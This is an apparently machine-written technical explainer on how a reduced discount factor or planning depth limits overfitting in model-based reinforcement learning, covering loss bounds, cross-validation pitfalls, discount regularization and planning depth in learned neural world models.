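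The theorem is about the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the set contains exactly one policy if no state has actions tied for the highest reward. Raising the factor can add policies to the set but never removes any. For S states and A actions, when the factor is close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S deterministic policies, unless the highest available reward is the same in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024 policies.

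No policy leaves the set, because a policy that is optimal for some process at a discount factor of 0.9 is also optimal for a slower version of that process at 0.99. In the slower version, at every step and whatever the action, the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. Each move then takes eleven times as long on average, and every policy is worth exactly ten times as much at 0.99 as it was in the original process at 0.9, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

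The proof that the set becomes large uses two states that the agent can never leave, one with the highest reward and one whose best reward is lower. In every other state, the action that a given policy takes leads to the better of these two states, and all other actions lead to the worse one. A patient enough agent will then follow that policy whatever the immediate rewards are.

This construction works when h − 1 exceeds 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two permanent rewards. If Δ is 0.5, a guidance factor just above 2/3 is enough. The set can therefore contain a quarter of all policies at factors well below 0.9, so the count can explain little of any difference between planning at 0.9 and at 0.99.

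*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) estimated the count for ten-state processes by drawing transition probabilities at random until no new optimal policies appeared. The count grew gradually with the discount factor, reaching about 20 policies at 0.99 according to the paper's fitted formula. Random transitions seldom resemble the ones in the proof, so this method misses most of the policies included in the theorem's count.

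The count is useless if the agent must also estimate the rewards, because any policy can then be optimal at any discount factor. Jiang and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely some policy's values can match random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. This complexity rose with the guidance factor in their simulations of 10,000 processes, but they did not prove that it always does.

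### The two terms of the loss bound

Let M be the number of policies in the set. With probability at least 1−ζ, the planning loss is at most

(H − h) + 2h²·√( ln(2SAM/ζ) / (2n) ).

The term H − h bounds the loss from looking less far ahead. The discount weights that the planner ignores add up to H − h, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can gain more than H − h from the rewards the planner ignores. The other term bounds the planning loss over the shorter horizon h, and comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality so that it holds for all M policies at once. Lengthening the planner's horizon lowers the first term and raises the second.

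The table gives both terms for ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.05. M is 1 when the guidance factor is 0. For the other guidance factors, M is set to its highest possible value, 1,024.

| Guidance factor | h | H − h | Sampling term, n = 20 | Sampling term, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 117 | 2.3 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 75 | 729 | 14.6 |
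| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 11,668 | 233 |

No policy can lose more than 100. With 20 samples per state-action pair and a guidance factor of 0.9, the bound is 207, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is lowest when the factor is 0 and the planner ignores the transition data, but it is still 99.8.

With M held constant, the bound is lowest when h is about √(n/(8L)), where L is the logarithm in the formula. Four times as much data therefore doubles the recommended horizon. A longer horizon with more data is plausible, and the rule for a known span also had a horizon proportional to √n. But the recommended value of h comes from two worst cases that rarely occur together.

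Arumugam and colleagues also evaluated the bound for processes of this size. They report that it is lowest at a guidance factor of 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples per pair, and at the true discount factor with more than 900,000. The formula roughly reproduces the 900,000 figure but not the 50,000 one. With 50,000 samples per pair, it gives a bound of 99 at a factor of 0 and about 90 at 0.96. A factor of 0 gives the lowest bound only below about a hundred samples per pair.

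The policy count M has little effect on the bound. Raising M from 1 to 1,024 increases the sampling term by 43% at most, while raising the guidance factor from 0 to 0.99 multiplies h² by 10,000. The bound favours short horizons mainly because errors accumulate over fewer steps, and only slightly because there are fewer policies.

H − h is also often far too high, because it is calculated as if the ignored rewards depended entirely on the policy. With the true breakdown probabilities, the courier services the van at any discount factor above 2/3. Planning at 0.9 when γ is 0.99 would therefore lose the courier no reward, although H − h is 90.

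### Experiments on random processes

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random processes with ten states and two actions. Each state-action pair could lead to five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities. The average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, the observed rewards included noise, and γ was 0.99. For each process, they generated 1,000 datasets of each size, consisting of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions. The datasets averaged between 2.5 and 25 transitions per pair, well below the horizon of 100.

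They planned on each estimated model with guidance factors from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and with 0.99. Loss was lowest at an intermediate factor and rose on either side. Averaged over all processes, the best factor rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best factor also tended to rise with more data for almost every individual process.

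In another test, planning with the true discount factor overfit even with 2 to 20 samples of every state-action pair, so the effect does not require poor coverage. As the guidance factor rose, the policy's value in the estimated model kept increasing, while its value in the true process rose and then fell. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the trajectory experiment without noise in the rewards and found the same pattern.

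The losses in these experiments were modest. In the test with equal samples, policies were worth roughly 70 to 82, and in the trajectory experiments the average planning loss was at most about 4. Random processes like these also favour short horizons, because most actions lead to a broad mix of states. A mistake therefore has few lasting effects, and the best policy depends mainly on the next few rewards. None of the processes was built to contain a trap like the third state of the three-state example.

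### When a shorter horizon makes the mistake more likely

In the three-state example with γ = 0.99, q = 0.05 and twenty samples, planning at 0.99 led to the wrong choice only when none of the samples contained a fall. Lowering the guidance factor to 0.9 raises the break-even point from 0.0101 to 0.111, so the planner also takes the risk after one or two falls. The probability of the wrong choice rises from 0.36 to 0.92, and the average loss from 11.9 to 30.7.

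More data would make this worse. With 100 samples, the probability of a wrong choice is about 0.04 when planning with a discount factor of 0.99, but more than 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.9. Even a planner that knew q exactly would take the risky action at the lower discount factor, because a permanent loss of income matters too little over ten steps.

In the two-state process with a temporary bonus, a short horizon had the opposite effect and prevented the mistake. The misled agent there gave up immediate income for future rewards that the model overestimated. In the three-state example, the misled agent takes a high immediate reward and overlooks a later loss. Lowering the discount factor favours immediate reward in both cases, so it corrects only the first kind of mistake.

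### Choosing the guidance factor from the data

An agent doesn't know in advance which kind of mistake it will make, so Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the guidance factor by cross-validation, a standard statistical method for setting such parameters. They randomly divide the recorded transitions into three parts. For each candidate factor, they plan on a model estimated from two of the parts, then evaluate the policy with the true γ in a model estimated from the third. They repeat this until each part has been used for evaluation, and choose the factor with the highest average value.

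On 10,000 random processes, this method came close to the best fixed discount factor at every sample size, which no single fixed factor did. A factor of 0.3 lost too much when data were plentiful, and 0.99 lost too much when data were scarce.

However, the validation values are biased because value is a nonlinear function of the estimated probabilities. Jiang and colleagues warn that a short-sighted policy may look good in a small validation model with too little randomness. The three-state example shows how serious this problem can be.

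Suppose the agent uses cross-validation to choose between discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, and exactly one of its twenty samples is a fall. Planning at 0.99 on the full sample would correctly choose the safe action. But cross-validation splits the samples into three parts of six or seven, and only one part contains the fall. When either of the other two is the validation set, the fall is in the planning data, so the planner chooses the safe action at 0.99, for a validation value of 50, and the risky action at 0.9, for a validation value of 100. When the validation set contains the fall, the planner chooses the risky action at both factors, for a validation value of about 6.

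The average is about 69 for the factor of 0.9 and 35 for 0.99, so the agent plans with 0.9 and takes the risky action. The probability of exactly one fall in twenty samples is 0.38. If there are no falls, the agent takes the risky action whichever factor it selects. Cross-validation therefore raises the probability of the wrong choice from 0.36 to at least 0.74.

### What a lower discount factor assumes about the process

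Rathnam and colleagues showed that planning with a smaller guidance factor gives exactly the same policy as planning with a larger one on a modified model. In the modified model, at each step, the agent moves according to a fixed probability distribution over next states with probability w, whatever the state and action, and otherwise moves as in the original estimated model. For any choice of that distribution, planning on the modified model with discount factor γ gives the same policy as planning on the original one with discount factor (1−w)γ.

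The anchored model for average reward is a special case of this. In both cases, the jumps add the same amount to the value of every action in every state, so they don't change which policy is best.

For γ = 0.99 and a guidance factor of 0.9, w is 1/11. If the jumps in the three-state example all led back to the start state, the agent would spend only eleven steps on average in the third state instead of staying there forever. That is why the risky action looks so much better when the planner uses 0.9.

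The equivalence can also be described in terms of imaginary observations. A common way to stabilize an estimate is to add a fixed number of them, spread over all next states, to the real counts, so that their influence fades as real data accumulate. Lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding them in proportion to the real observations, so they make up the same share of the total for every pair, however reliable its estimate is. With a guidance factor of 0.9, a pair with 1,000 real observations gets 100 imaginary ones, and a pair with ten gets one.

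Rathnam and colleagues tested the consequences on Jiang and colleagues' random processes and on two standard problems, River Swim and Loop. They drew state-action pairs uniformly at random, so the counts were only slightly uneven. Even so, adding the same number of imaginary observations to every pair gave lower losses than reducing the discount factor, over a range of strengths in all three settings. When the counts were exactly equal, the two methods gave identical losses, as the theorem implies.

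They also derived a separate weight for the imaginary observations of each pair, chosen to minimize the average squared error in its transition probabilities. If the pair has N real observations, the weight is

w = K/(K + N), with K = Σ P(1−P) / Σ (1/S − P)²,

where the sums run over the next states and P is the true probability of each. For an action that leads to either of two states with equal probability, in a process with ten states, K is 1.25. The weight is then 0.2 with five observations and 0.02 with fifty.

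This method needed no tuning and did better than a lower discount factor in the three settings. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, where the agent decides each month whether to give the drug, its loss was close to the lowest that either of the other methods reached with its best tuning.

The weight depends on the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't have. Rathnam and colleagues usually substitute the observed frequencies, but this fails when the agent most needs help. After a single observation, the estimated model gives the observed outcome a probability of 1, so P(1−P) is zero for every next state, and so is the weight. The same happens in the three-state example when twenty samples include no falls. Their alternative, averaging over many plausible sets of probabilities, avoids an exact zero. They also acknowledge that accurate transition probabilities do not guarantee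 a good policy.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for several methods that learn values without a model, lowering the discount factor is likewise the same as adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the method minimizes. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes lowering the discount factor as planning as if the values of all state-action pairs were closer together than the data imply.

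### Other ways to restrain the planner

A short horizon can also help when the model is wrong for reasons other than a small sample. Jiang and colleagues credit Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with first showing this, in 2008, for approximation errors. More data does not remove these errors, which arise, for example, when a planner treats several different states as one. According to Arumugam and colleagues, Petrik and Scherrer also gave the first bounds on the loss from using a smaller discount factor.

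Arumugam and colleagues generalized the loss bound to any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the shortfall of the best policy in the set plus twice the largest evaluation error of any policy in the set. Adding policies to the set can only lower the shortfall and raise the largest evaluation error.

One restriction they tried was planning as though a random action would sometimes replace the chosen one. This makes it harder to tailor a policy to the details of an inaccurate model, because the plan must still work after some random moves. Their worst-case bound on the value lost to this restriction is again very high, at 92 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99 and the chance of a random action is 10%. But on the random processes, the loss curves were almost a mirror image of those for the guidance factor. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell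 as the data grew. They suspect that randomness works partly by shortening the effective horizon, since it makes distant states harder to predict.

Their other restriction limits the policy directly. They trained a neural network on 40,000 episodes of 200 steps to predict the motion of a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. They then trained policy networks of different sizes inside this model. Larger policy networks kept performing better in the model, but in Lunar Lander itself, performance declined beyond about 250 hidden units. The model had only two 32-unit layers and was trained on eight million steps, so sampling noise is probably not the main source of its error.

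Better information can make these restraints unnecessary. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks with slightly different transition probabilities. In a test with ten states and two actions, they mixed the estimated probabilities with the true average over all tasks. With the same data on the current task, giving more weight to this average lowered the loss and lengthened the best planning horizon.

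An agent can estimate the average transition probabilities from earlier tasks. Khetarpal and colleagues give this average a weight of about 1/(σ²n + 1) after many tasks, where n is the number of samples per state-action pair and σ is the largest amount by which any transition probability differs from its average. If σ is 0.1, the average has a weight of 95% with five samples per pair and 9% with a thousand. Unlike a lower discount factor, this correction shrinks as data accumulate.

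### Planning depth in learned neural models

Planners for robots and simulated bodies usually use a neural network to predict the next state, and look only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) tests how the number of steps it looks ahead affects such a planner. Before each action, the planner generates 128 candidate action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and generates new candidates similar to the best ones. After six rounds of this, it carries out only the first action of its plan, then observes the real state and plans again.

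The researchers trained the system for 100,000 steps with a planning depth of six, then changed the depth without retraining. The table gives the total reward per episode on four simulated control tasks and the model's squared prediction error after 20 steps.

| Task | Depth 6 | Best depth tested | Reward at best depth | Depth 20 | Prediction error at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 7.3 |
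| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | 9.5 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | 14.1 |

The best depth was between 6 and 14 on every task. At a depth of 20, Finger Spin lost 86% of its reward, although planning took more than three times as long. The gains at greater depths on Cartpole (4.7) and Cheetah (11.8) are less certain, because they are not much larger than the standard deviations in reward across three training runs at a depth of six (3.8 and 8.4).

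Planning depth in this system differs from a guidance discount factor. The planner discounts by 0.99 throughout and adds a learned estimate of the value of the state where its predictions stop. With a depth of six, it therefore still accounts for what happens after six steps, but through the value estimate instead of further predictions.

How far ahead a model can predict depends on how its errors grow. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives the rates. In a chaotic system, a small error multiplies by a constant factor at each step, so the number of predictable steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's accuracy. For the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic model of convection, a tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by about 2.5 units of time, however accurate the model already is. If errors add up instead of multiplying, the same improvement makes the forecast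 ten times as long.

But the best planning depth is not the length of an accurate forecast, because a planner only has to rank its candidate actions correctly and can correct its course after every observation. Prediction error alone does not explain the results in the table, since the error is largest on Reacher but reward drops much more on Finger Spin. *HaM-World* also compares its model with an established one, TD-MPC2, on 600 test states with the same 64 candidate sequences for each. TD-MPC2 has the smaller prediction error at 20 steps on all four tasks, yet it picked the best candidate only 15% of the time, compared with 33% for HaM-World.

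Three limits can make deep planning fail in such a system. There may be too little training data, which causes the sampling error that Jiang and colleagues studied on random processes. The network may be unable to represent the true dynamics however much data it has. And the search may be too small to find the best plan even in a perfect model. On Finger Spin, each action is two numbers, so a six-step plan requires choosing 12 numbers and a twenty-step plan requires choosing 40, but the search considers the same number of candidate plans at both lengths.

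Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of limited search separately on RockSample, a test problem in which a robot with an unreliable sensor looks for valuable rocks. Their planner had an accurate simulator, so only computing time limited it. It evaluated actions by simulating 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. Planning to an intermediate depth earned the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations. The best depth can therefore be well below the task's real length even when the model has no error.

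Running the same search on the real simulator instead of the learned model would show how much of the loss on Finger Spin comes from the search. Retraining the same network on more data would show how much comes from sampling error. *HaM-World* changes only the depth, so its results show that planning 20 steps ahead hurt performance on three of the four tasks, but not which of the three limits was responsible.
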